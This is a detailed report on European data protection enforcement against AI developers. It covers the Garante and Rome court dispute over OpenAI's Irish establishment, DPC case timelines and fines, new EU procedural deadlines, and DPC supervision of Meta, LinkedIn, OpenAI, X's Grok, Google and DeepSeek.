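Even then, the DPC could presumably still act for people in Ireland, though that would do little for the 440 people in Italy. ChatGPT had users in Ireland too, and before February 2024 the DPC had the same power over its own territory as every other authority.

The table shows how the three positions apply to a company that opens a genuine Irish establishment during an Italian investigation. It omits the exceptions for local and urgent cases.

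| Breach | Garante's reading | Court's reading | Critics' view of where the court's reading leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished before the move, such as the failure to report the data breach | The Garante | The DPC, unless the Garante issued its final decision before the move | Possibly nobody, at least for people in Italy. The critics themselves would let the Garante act |
| Continuing across the move, such as inaccurate answers about people | The DPC | The DPC, with the same exception | The DPC, though their argument casts doubt on its power over the period before the move |
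| Begun after the move | The DPC | The DPC | The DPC |

The dispute is therefore mostly about the first row, which matters a good deal for AI developers because many of the alleged breaches concern what a company failed to do before it launched a product. A developer can correct a privacy notice or add an age check within weeks, and then argue that the breach is over.

### What a developer gains by moving

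PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes the judgment as a playbook for companies from outside the EU. A developer launches without a European office and accepts whatever emergency measures follow. If fines look likely, it opens a real subsidiary in the country whose regulator it prefers, and that regulator takes over all the pending cases. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and faces about a dozen national investigations.

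A developer that planned its move this way could get the same result as OpenAI, because the court's test depends on dates, not motives. Nothing in the judgment shows that OpenAI itself planned it. OpenAI incorporated the Irish company six days before the Italian ban, and says it had begun the work before the data breach.

Changing its regulator does not protect a developer from an emergency order that an authority has already made. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, Italy's ban changed ChatGPT within weeks, as OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. To change its regulator, the developer must also set up a lasting office, with the costs that brings, and complete the move before any authority reaches a final decision.

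The Garante waited almost ten months after its emergency order to open sanction proceedings. Under the court's test, it would have kept its competence if it had issued the fine before 15 February 2024. Other authorities can decide sooner, but the rule then favours quick investigations over thorough ones. It also gives a company under investigation a reason to answer slowly.

No other authority's case has progressed as far as Italy's. Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations of ChatGPT, but according to Cross-Border Data Forum, none had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026. The taskforce's report gave only preliminary views. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of one authority told the article's author that its decision was ready and would appear soon.

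### The appeal and the files in Dublin

When the court announced the result in March 2026, the Garante had not seen the reasons and could not yet say whether it would appeal. The reasons became public on 28 May. In June, PPC Land still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation as possible, and no appeal has been publicly reported since.

Christakis and Monga want the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on whether a lead authority's power extends to conduct that predates the developer's EU establishment. A national court can refer that question only in a case it is hearing, and there is no sign of a reference so far. If the Garante has not appealed, a reference will have to come from another dispute, perhaps over a DPC decision about ChatGPT's launch or another developer's move. Until then, the Rome judgment remains a first-instance ruling by a single judge, which other courts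 are free to reject.

The DPC should already hold part of the Italian file. In November 2024 the Garante ordered the transfer to the DPC of its material on inaccurate answers and legitimate interests, and other authorities sent their own files. The DPC has also known about the data breach since OpenAI reported it in March 2023, and it asked for more information three weeks after receiving the report.

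The Garante kept five of the breaches, and the Tribunale di Roma annulled its decision on them. The court also released OpenAI's guarantee and left each side to pay its own costs, but it did not order the Garante to send anything to the DPC. The law firm's prediction that the file will move there therefore depends on the Garante handing it over and the DPC taking it up. The DPC became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, but there is no public account of what it has done with any of the launch-period files.

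## How long do cases take under a lead authority, and why?

A lead authority has usually taken two and a half to seven years to decide a major case against a large platform. The company then appeals, and in Ireland it pays nothing until the courts confirm the fine. Most of the wait comes before the lead authority circulates a draft decision, and the other authorities cannot object until it does.

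### Six major decisions

The table counts calendar months from the first complaint to the final decision. Where the authority acted on its own initiative, the count starts when it opened the inquiry. The dates come from the authorities' decisions and announcements. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, led the Amazon case, and the DPC led the other five. "Transfers" means making Europeans' data available outside the EU, in the United States for Meta and in China for TikTok.

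| Case | Start | Draft | Final decision | Months | Fine | Did the EDPB change the outcome? | Position in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, privacy information | December 2018 | December 2020 | August 2021 | 32 | €225m | Yes. It found further breaches and required a higher fine | The EU's General Court must now hear WhatsApp's challenge |
| Meta, advertising on Facebook and Instagram | May 2018 | October 2021 for Facebook, April 2022 for Instagram | December 2022 | 55 | €390m | Yes. It rejected a legal basis that the drafts had accepted | Under appeal |
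| Meta, transfers | August 2020 | July 2022 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2bn | Yes. The draft had proposed no fine | Under appeal |
| TikTok, transfers | September 2021 | February 2025 | April 2025 | 43 | €530m | No | Fine upheld, but the DPC must reconsider its order to suspend transfers |
| LinkedIn, advertising | May 2018 | July 2024 | October 2024 | 77 | €310m | No | Supreme Court to hear a preliminary dispute |
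| Amazon, advertising | May 2018 | — | July 2021 | 38 | €746m | No | Fine annulled, most findings upheld |

Neither authority had collected any of these fines by September 2026.

The five Irish cases took 240 months in total, and the DPC spent 203 of them getting to a first draft. The other 37 months cover the objections, the EDPB's decisions and the DPC's work on the final texts. No other authority objected in the slowest case, which was against LinkedIn.

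The EDPB's interventions made a large difference to the penalties. PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* reports that the DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million in the WhatsApp case, which the EDPB found inadequate. The final fine was at least four times the proposed amount, and the dispute added eight months to the case.

The time counted for the Meta transfers case leaves out most of the dispute. Max Schrems first complained to the Irish DPC about Facebook's transfers in June 2013, almost ten years before the fine. The DPC opened the inquiry listed in the table only after the EU's highest court had ruled on the matter twice.

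Two decisions from autumn 2026 took even longer than LinkedIn's. In September the DPC fined Google €403 million over location data, after eight findings of infringement (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026)). In October it fined Tinder €11 million (The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026)). The DPC had announced both inquiries in February 2020, about 79 months before the Google decision and 80 months before the Tinder decision. These two cases don't show that the DPC is getting slower, because any case that opened in 2020 and ended in 2026 took a long time, and newer cases that end quickly could still bring the average down.

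### What happens after a fine

By September 2026, the DPC had issued about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). Fines from 2022 account for €17 million of the money paid (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026).

These numbers are weak evidence of how hard the DPC tries to collect, because Irish law requires a court to confirm every fine and bars the DPC from collecting while an appeal is pending. The DPC told The Irish Times that it considered none of the fines uncollectable. Companies have gone to court over all but two of its completed investigations of large technology firms, as Foo and Kar-Gupta (2026) report in *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*.

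Many of the appeals depend on WhatsApp's. WhatsApp sued the EDPB over the binding decision behind its fine, and in December 2022 the EU's General Court refused to hear the case, ruling that WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision. The Court of Justice reversed this in February 2026. It held that the EDPB's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it left the DPC no discretion (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (2026)). The case went back to the General Court, which has yet to rule on whether WhatsApp broke the law, more than seven years after the DPC opened the inquiry.

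The courts have barely considered the facts in LinkedIn's appeal either. The parties first want them to settle what kind of appeal Irish law allows, including how closely a judge may review the DPC's decision and whether a company may bring new evidence. The High Court heard those questions in December 2025, and the Supreme Court has since agreed to consider them (The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026)).

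An appeal can also delay an order to change a practice, which usually matters more to users than a fine. The DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its transfers to China into compliance or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the court froze the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. The court later upheld the fine and the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, 2026). The DPC was reconsidering it in June 2026, more than a year after its decision (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

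In Amazon's case in Luxembourg, by contrast, the company changed its practices and the fine fell. The CNPD had found in 2021 that Amazon's targeted advertising breached the GDPR. On 12 March 2026, Luxembourg's Administrative Court agreed that Amazon could not rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis and had not informed people properly. The court did not need to rule on the CNPD's order to comply because Amazon had already obeyed it by the hearing (CNPD (2026)).

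The court annulled the fine because the law changed after the CNPD's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon was at fault. PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746m GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026) lists this as one of two legally required analyses that were missing. The CNPD must now carry out both analyses and decide whether to impose a fine at all, almost eight years after the first complaint.

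The CNPD lost its penalty against Amazon but got the change in conduct it had asked for, which headlines such as Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) leave out. A long appeal weakens enforcement most when it also suspends the order, as it did for TikTok.

### What the annual figures count

The six decisions are a small and unusual sample. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Annual Report 2025* covers far more cases. Since 2018 the DPC has been lead authority for 1,927 valid cross-border complaints. By the end of 2025 it had concluded 1,519 (79%), leaving 408 open. The backlog grew by 107 in 2025, because 315 complaints arrived and the DPC concluded 208.

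These totals don't show how long cases took, and each complaint counts equally. Giving a person a copy of their data counts as one conclusion, and so would a ruling on Facebook's advertising model. Of the 208 complaints concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable settlement and six in a decision. A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, but it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law.

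Large inquiries are counted separately. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025. Of the seven final decisions it issued through the cooperation procedure that year, only the TikTok decision concerned a large-scale inquiry. The other six resolved individual complaints, and two of those found no breach. The DPC also issued 88 provisional decisions in cross-border cases, so the number of final decisions may rise.

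Complainants' own records do not show how long a typical case takes either. In late 2025, noyb's page on the DPC listed only four pending complaints, including one against OpenAI. The four had been open for between eight and fifteen months. The page gave no average for pending or closed cases. Its list covers recent complaints from one organisation and omits older disputes that the DPC has already decided.

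The DPC looks strongest when measured by fines. In January 2025 the law firm DLA Piper put total GDPR fines since 2018 at €5.88 billion, of which Ireland had imposed €3.5 billion, or about 60%. That survey included the UK and counted fines still under appeal, including Amazon's. Ireland's share is high partly because of which companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Its total also includes increases that the EDPB forced on the DPC.

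### The same complaints in France

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed four complaints with nearly the same argument, that users had to accept the processing of their data or lose the service. France's CNIL acted on the complaint against Google without waiting for Ireland's DPC, and fined the company €50 million in 2019, after eight months. The complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp ended up with the DPC, which took 55 months to decide on Facebook and Instagram.

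The CNIL has since fined several companies over cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. Cookies fall under a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, which has no one-stop-shop. Each national authority enforces the directive on its own territory, even against a company whose GDPR lead authority is in another country.

| CNIL case | Start | Decision | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
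| Google, consent on Android phones (GDPR) | May 2018 | January 2019 | 8 | €50m |
| Amazon, cookies | December 2019 | December 2020 | 12 | €35m |
| Google, cookies | March 2020 | December 2020 | 9 | €100m |
| Google, refusing cookies | June 2021 | December 2021 | 6 | €150m |
| Google, cookies and advertisements in Gmail | August 2022 | September 2025 | 37 | €325m |

The months in the first and last rows are counted from a complaint. In the other three rows, they are counted from the CNIL's first inspection, which makes those cases look somewhat shorter than they would on the measure used for Ireland, but the gap is still wide. France's highest administrative court also upheld the first three fines within about a year and a half of each decision.

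Part of the difference comes from the subject of the case. An inspector can open a website, see which cookies it sets before the visitor agrees to anything, and have most of the evidence within an hour. To judge TikTok's data transfers, the DPC had to assess Chinese law and the technical controls on staff access. But an authority acting alone can also be slow. The CNIL took 37 months over its most recent Google case, in which no other authority had a say, and the DPC took less time over WhatsApp.

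The complaints of May 2018 are a better test because the law and the argument were the same, but the companies' defences differed. Google relied on its users' consent, which the CNIL could examine directly. Meta had switched to claiming that its contract with users justified the processing, which raised a harder legal question that the authorities disagreed on. Still, only 14 of the 55 months in the Facebook case came after the draft. Even if the DPC had needed nobody's agreement, it would have taken more than three years at the same pace.

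### Why the drafts take so long

The DPC's purely Irish cases help show how much delay comes from the one-stop-shop and how much from the DPC itself. No foreign regulator takes part in them, and they often involve public bodies and simple facts. In October 2019 the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It completed its reports in March 2021 and issued a draft decision in December 2025, four years and nine months later. Dublin's education and training board reported a data breach in November 2018 and received its decision in June 2025, even though it accepted every finding in the draft.

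These cases count against the idea that cooperation between authorities causes most of the delay. They also weaken the common suspicion that Ireland goes slowly to protect companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue, since a hospital laboratory brings neither. They do not rule out that motive, because the DPC may have put its best people on the technology cases and left the Irish ones waiting. The two kinds of delay would then have different causes.

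Other evidence on economic interest is mixed. The EDPB made the outcome harsher in three of the six major cases, which fits the view that the DPC is lenient towards companies based in Ireland. But leniency need not cause delay, because a regulator that wanted to shield a company could close the case quickly. Luxembourg has a similar interest in Amazon, yet its authority fined the company after 38 months, and the fine was then the largest under the GDPR. A host country's influence may be easier to see in the regulator's budget, which the government controls.

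The Data Protection Commission (DPC) received €29.12 million for 2025, about €1 million more than the year before, and ended the year with 295 staff. New cases rose by 45% that year, to 16,160. The DPC attributes some of the extra work to complaints written with AI tools, which tend to be longer and sometimes contain invalid requests. It also handled 6,521 data breach notifications and 1,015 requests for help from other European regulators. A staff shortage could easily explain why a finished inquiry report waits years for a decision, but nobody has published the figures needed to test this, such as the hours spent on each inquiry or the time each one sat idle.

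Companies mostly sue after the decision, so their lawsuits cannot account for the months in the first table, though there are exceptions. Facebook challenged the transfers inquiry soon after it opened, and the Irish High Court froze the inquiry from September 2020 to May 2021. In another case, a user asked Meta in 2018 for data it held about them. The DPC produced a preliminary draft in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court two months later. The threat of such challenges probably also slows the DPC in cases nobody has yet taken to court, because it gives the DPC reason to document every step.

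The DPC has also spent time on litigation it chose to bring. In December 2022 the EDPB told it to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as health data. The DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB had no power to order new investigations. It lost in January 2025, more than two years after the EDPB's instruction.

More complex cases do not consistently take longer. The DPC spent about as long on the Tinder inquiry, which led to an €11 million fine, as on the inquiry into Google's location data. It decided the Meta transfers inquiry, which had consequences for trade between the EU and the United States, in less than half that time. The size of a fine is only a rough measure of a case's difficulty, but these cases suggest that an inquiry's place in the queue affects its duration at least as much as its difficulty does.

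The DPC can say in its defence that decisions are only part of its work. It reported 498 supervisory contacts with multinational technology companies in 2025, and argues that these let it raise problems before a company starts using people's data. If that works, it prevents harm sooner than a fine could. Outsiders have trouble checking, because most of these exchanges are private and the number of contacts does not show what changed as a result.

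The evidence suggests that the delay arises inside the lead authority, before it issues a draft decision. It does not show how much of the delay comes from too few staff, caution about lawsuits or choices about priorities. The one-stop-shop makes the effect worse, because when the Irish authority is slow on a case about Facebook, users in all the other countries wait as well.

### The deadlines that start in 2027

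The EU has responded with a procedural law, Regulation 2025/2518, which was published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*) and entered into force on 1 January 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, a law firm's briefing, cites differences between national procedures as a main reason for the law. The regulation replaces the GDPR's instruction to submit a draft "without delay" with fixed time limits (European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2025).

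| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The authority that receives a complaint sends it to the likely lead authority | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority confirms that it is competent, or asks the EDPB to decide | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| The lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, or 12 months in simple cases |
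| One extension for complex cases | Up to 12 more months |
| If nobody objects, the lead authority adopts its decision | 1 month |
| If another authority objects, the lead authority revises the draft or refers the dispute to the EDPB | 3 months |

Suppose someone in Lyon complains on 5 April 2027 about Larch AI, the hypothetical developer with a Dublin headquarters. The DPC would have to confirm its role by the end of June and submit a draft by the end of September 2028, or a year later if it used the full extension. None of the five Irish cases with a known draft date would have met the 15-month limit. Only the WhatsApp case and the case on Meta's transfers would have met the 27-month limit with the full extension.

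The summary of key issues may be the most useful change, because it will let other authorities comment on the scope of a case within months rather than discover years later that the lead authority left something out. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint, the EDPB must settle it early. That could have avoided the dispute over sensitive data at Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

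The penalties for lateness are weak. Under Article 14, a decision is still valid if it is late. A complainant can sue an authority for failing to act, and the court must consider whether the authority missed a deadline. If the lead authority has extended its time limit and still produces no draft, another authority that had already warned of a need to act may adopt temporary measures on its own territory without proving urgency. It does not gain this right if the lead authority misses the 15-month limit without extending it.

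It is also unclear when the time limit starts in an inquiry that an authority opens on its own initiative. Article 12 counts from when the lead authority confirms its competence, a step that Article 4 ties to the receipt of a complaint. The articles give no other starting point, although the regulation also covers own-initiative inquiries. The inquiries into WhatsApp, Meta's transfers and TikTok's transfers were all of this kind.

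The new time limits apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, and they exclude purely domestic cases (Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*). The 53 cross-border inquiries that the DPC had open at the end of 2025, including the one into Grok's training data, will therefore finish under the old rules, which set no deadline.

*A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, warned that the text "may entrench old problems and create new ones". The extra steps partly support that view. Before it can submit a draft that finds a breach, a lead authority will normally have to write the summary, answer comments on it, circulate preliminary findings and hear the company. If the case goes to the EDPB, a check on the objections and a further hearing can add up to six weeks. A well-staffed authority may manage all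 this in 15 months, but the regulation provides no money for authorities that lack staff.

It also does nothing to shorten the years of court proceedings after a decision. Irish courts will still have to confirm each fine, and the WhatsApp ruling has given companies a second way to bring a challenge, through the EU courts, whenever the EDPB intervenes. The preamble calls it "preferable" for companies to wait for the final decision before challenging individual steps, unless a step does irreversible harm to their rights. That wording might not stop another lawsuit like Meta's against a preliminary draft.

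## What has Ireland's authority done about AI developers?

Ireland's DPC has dealt with AI developers mostly by reviewing their plans before launch and recommending changes. It took X to court in 2024 over the training of Grok and has opened formal inquiries into X and Google. But it has not published a decision on whether any company trained a generative AI model lawfully, or announced a formal inquiry into OpenAI or Anthropic.

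### Supervision and formal inquiry

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) uses "supervision" to mean its work outside complaints and inquiries. A company tells the DPC about a planned product, or the DPC asks about one, and the company hands over documents such as its data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this written analysis of the risks to people when processing is high-risk. DPC staff then raise concerns and recommend changes. The DPC's report on supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes this as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that lets the DPC influence a product's design before any processing starts. In 2025 the DPC initiated 200 of its 352 direct supervision contacts with technology companies, and the companies initiated the rest.

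A recommendation does not bind the company, so if the company refuses to follow it, the DPC has to use a stronger power. Section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the DPC open an inquiry, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. An inquiry can end in a binding decision with a reprimand, an order or a fine. In urgent cases, section 134 lets the DPC ask the High Court to suspend the processing.

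The DPC's supervision team works independently of the units that handle complaints and inquiries, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads*. This separation may make companies more willing to show the team unfinished products. It also means a developer can be discussing one product with the supervision team while another part of the DPC investigates the developer.

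### About 180 AI products in five years

The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) reports that its supervision team dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies it names include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. It also names DeepSeek, which has no known European company, so the DPC does not limit supervision to companies for which it is the lead authority. Anthropic is not named, but the list ends with "and others".

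A deputy commissioner told a Dublin conference in May 2026 that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). The total of 180 also includes age checks, facial recognition and recommender systems, so it is a poor guide to how closely the DPC watches frontier models. Some of the work is minor, such as a 2025 review of a customer service chatbot for the online marketplace Etsy that could answer only from Etsy's own support material.

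Transparency was the most common problem. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) states that it featured in 72% of the supervision team's "decisions", which the DPC itself calls recommendations. Some companies had reasons for saying little. For example, criminals might evade a fraud-detection system if they learned how it worked. The DPC holds that companies must inform people before using their data, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. It also objected to notices that were hard to find or attached to features people did not use.

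The other main subject was "legitimate interests", the legal basis on which companies train AI without asking for consent. A company has to identify an interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. The DPC can criticise this assessment during supervision, but it can only rule on whether the assessment satisfies the GDPR in a formal decision.

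### What companies changed

Meta's case had the largest practical effect. In June 2024, at the DPC's request, Meta paused its plan to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. It sent the DPC revised documents in February 2025 and went ahead that May. By then it had agreed to notify all users and give them more time to object or make old posts private. It had also simplified its objection form and added steps to remove identifying details and filter the training data and the model's output. Users still had to object if they wanted to keep their public posts out.

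LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it would start training its own models on European members' data that November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn limited the training data to fewer types and a shorter period. It also strengthened its measures to exclude users under 18 and added filters for sensitive material, such as posts in trade union groups.

The Data Protection Commission decided that LinkedIn's changes made further intervention unnecessary "at present", but it stresses that it has not approved LinkedIn's or Meta's training or found it compliant. Both companies must report on how well their safeguards work, LinkedIn within five months of starting and Meta after completing a training run with European data.

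OpenAI's case concerned ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing flights or booking a restaurant. OpenAI told the DPC about it in February 2025, five months before the EU launch. The DPC read the impact assessment and asked for a demonstration of the system behind the product to see the safeguards OpenAI had described. This gave the DPC more access than a complaint about a finished product usually provides.

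OpenAI's changes were modest, however. It revised a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens and added notices that users should monitor the agent because it could act on their behalf. The DPC gives these as examples, so there may have been others. None of these examples altered what the agent could do, whereas LinkedIn's changes affected what went into its models.

### The court case and inquiries over Grok

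X began training Grok on Europeans' public posts in May 2024 and let users opt out. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the High Court that August, after what it calls "extensive engagement" with the company. This was the DPC's first use of section 134 and the first such action by any lead authority. X called the order the DPC sought "unwarranted" and complained that the DPC was singling it out (Euronews (2024)).

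Within days, X gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise the court can enforce. It covered posts X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024). In September X made its commitment permanent and the DPC ended the case. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* describes the result as a permanent end to training on Europeans' public posts. The August undertaking was much narrower, and if the permanent version kept the same wording, X remained free to use later posts.

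The court never had to decide whether the training was lawful. Noyb argued that the DPC had avoided the core violations, and complained to nine other authorities (Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*). The DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on the wider legal questions, including how far companies process personal data at each stage of training and running a model (Law Society Gazette's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X*). The EDPB issued the opinion in December 2024, so the dispute led to guidance for other developers.

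In April 2025 the DPC opened its formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for the training, whether the training was compatible with the purpose for which X collected the posts, and what X told its users. By the end of the year X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information. The DPC has not announced a result. In February 2026 it opened its separate inquiry into Grok's sexualised images.

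### The inquiry into Google's PaLM 2

The Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into Google Ireland Limited on 12 September 2024. The inquiry concerns whether Google had to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, a language model it released in 2023, and whether it did so. Google told Fortune (2024) that it would work constructively with the commission.

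By then, as Fortune pointed out, Google's AI products already ran on Gemini, PaLM 2's successor. More than two years later, the inquiry has no published outcome. A finding against Google could still matter because it would show other developers when they need an assessment. But the inquiry is too narrow to settle whether Google was allowed to train on the data.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The DPC has closed at least one complaint against OpenAI. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train any model, its legal basis for doing so, and the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. They were dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to the DPC on 2 April 2024, and the DPC first wrote to OpenAI about it almost six months later,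 on 25 September.

OpenAI replied within three weeks, sending the complainant the personal data it held and saying that it trained on publicly available information from the internet. The complainant was still dissatisfied, so OpenAI wrote again in November. It said that its training data has no index linking text to particular people. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that won't find everything about a person. A search for the complainant's address found nothing. OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

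The DPC then asked the complainant to get in touch if they were unhappy with the outcome. It heard nothing and treated the complaint as withdrawn. The DPC had favoured a settlement partly because it would vindicate the person's rights "swiftly", but its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) is dated 9 May, 19 months after the original complaint. The exchange with OpenAI took only six weeks of that time.

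The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their data, but OpenAI had acknowledged that it could not find all the data about a person in its training set. The case was settled without the DPC saying whether searching for an email address was enough. That question affects every developer that trains on web text, and a formal decision could have answered it.

No formal inquiry into OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known. The DPC had 87 inquiries open at the end of 2025, including domestic ones, and its annual report describes only some of them, so an unannounced inquiry is possible. Either noyb's complaint about false information or the files on ChatGPT's launch could lead to an inquiry into OpenAI. Anthropic does not appear in the DPC's published accounts of its AI supervision.

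### Private messages and AI agents

In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that X's agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a POLITICO report relayed on 17 November by EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On EconoTimes' account, X agreed to a request about one source of data and could continue the rest of Grok's training. Some coverage made this sound like a ban, including Gerke's headline, *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* ("Irish data protection authorities stop Grok training").

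The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does not appear to have announced the request, but on 4 December it published a statement on the same subject, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). It had been talking to several global technology companies "in recent weeks" about agents that users connect to their email or direct messages. Users who do this also expose messages from friends and colleagues, who probably don't know the agent exists.

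Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private messages. The DPC told them that such training breaches the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also promised not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health information, but talks about this continue. The DPC says it will take further action where necessary.

This is the most far-reaching result of the DPC's AI supervision so far. Within weeks, the DPC stopped a category of training at several companies and told every other developer what it thinks the law requires. But the statement does not name the companies, so users of ChatGPT, Claude or Grok cannot tell whether the commitments protect them. It also does not mention models already trained on such data, which matters if the reports about X are correct. These commitments are weaker than the undertaking X gave in 2024 because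 the companies made them to the regulator, not a court. If a company broke its commitment, the DPC would probably have to open an inquiry and prove a breach of the GDPR.

### How much supervision can achieve

The DPC's argument that early contact prevents infringements is especially strong for AI training. OpenAI's offer to the Dutch complainant applied only to future training runs, so it would not change the models the company had already trained. Meta held off training on Europeans' posts for about eleven months at the DPC's request. The Grok inquiry began after X had used the posts, and eight months later the DPC was still collecting information. The 2024 court case also gave other companies a reason to take the DPC's recommendations seriously.

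Most of the evidence for these successes comes from the DPC itself. It publishes summaries of the changes, but not the companies' original plans or its full recommendations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether LinkedIn gave up data it wanted or had asked for more than it needed, expecting to negotiate. Some companies might also have rewritten their notices without being asked.

Supervision sets no precedent either. Meta's change to its objection form did not legally oblige other developers to offer a similar one. Since there is no finding to appeal, the courts get no chance to rule on whether the DPC asked for too much or too little.

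The other European authorities also lose influence. The DPC consults them, but they can object under Article 60 only to a draft decision, and supervision does not produce one. An authority that considers Meta's safeguards too weak would therefore have to ask the EDPB for a general opinion or find a power to act on its own.

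## Which regulators can act when they are not the lead authority, or when there is none?

The one-stop-shop limits other regulators only in GDPR cases, and only if the company has an establishment in the EU. A developer with no European office can face every national data protection authority separately. Any developer can also face authorities that enforce consumer, online safety or criminal law, as well as regulators outside the EU, such as the UK's. Enforcing a decision is harder, and depends mostly on whether the developer has money, staff or business in the regulator's country.

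### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot spread through Europe in January 2025 without a European company behind it. On 28 January the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, from which sources and on what legal basis. The next day the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, according to Reuters' *Italy’s regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*. DeepSeek rejected the questions, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that the GDPR did not apply to it, according to *Oops! It Did It Again*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester.

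That position was weak because Article 3 covers services offered to people in the EU, even free ones. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) orders two Chinese companies, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek, to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as they receive the order. The Garante used its ordinary power under Article 58 to restrict processing. It did not need the urgency procedure because DeepSeek had no lead authority.

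The Garante addressed the order to the two companies, not to internet providers, although news reports called it a block. Some people who had already downloaded the app could still use it, and the website remained accessible, according to Madhyamam's *Italy's watchdog blocks Chinese AI DeepSeek*. The Garante kept investigating, partly to establish how the data DeepSeek had already collected affected people's rights (Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). It does not appear to have published a final decision or lifted the order.

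None of the dozen or so European authorities investigating DeepSeek is publicly known to have fined it. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the scope of its ChatGPT taskforce to help authorities coordinate AI cases like DeepSeek's.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek, which has no European office, through companies that do. In May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of users' data to China lawful, stop them or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires both companies to examine such a report promptly, but they may disagree with it. Neither had announced a removal by the end of 2025, and no court had tested whether unlawful data transfers make an app "illegal content".

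DeepSeek cooperated more in a consumer law case. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, investigated how DeepSeek warned users that its chatbot can invent facts. It closed the case in April 2026 without a fine or a finding of infringement, after DeepSeek offered commitments that the authority made binding (PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026)). In October, DeepSeek was also among ten developers that had changed how they handle personal data, or promised to, after pressure from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

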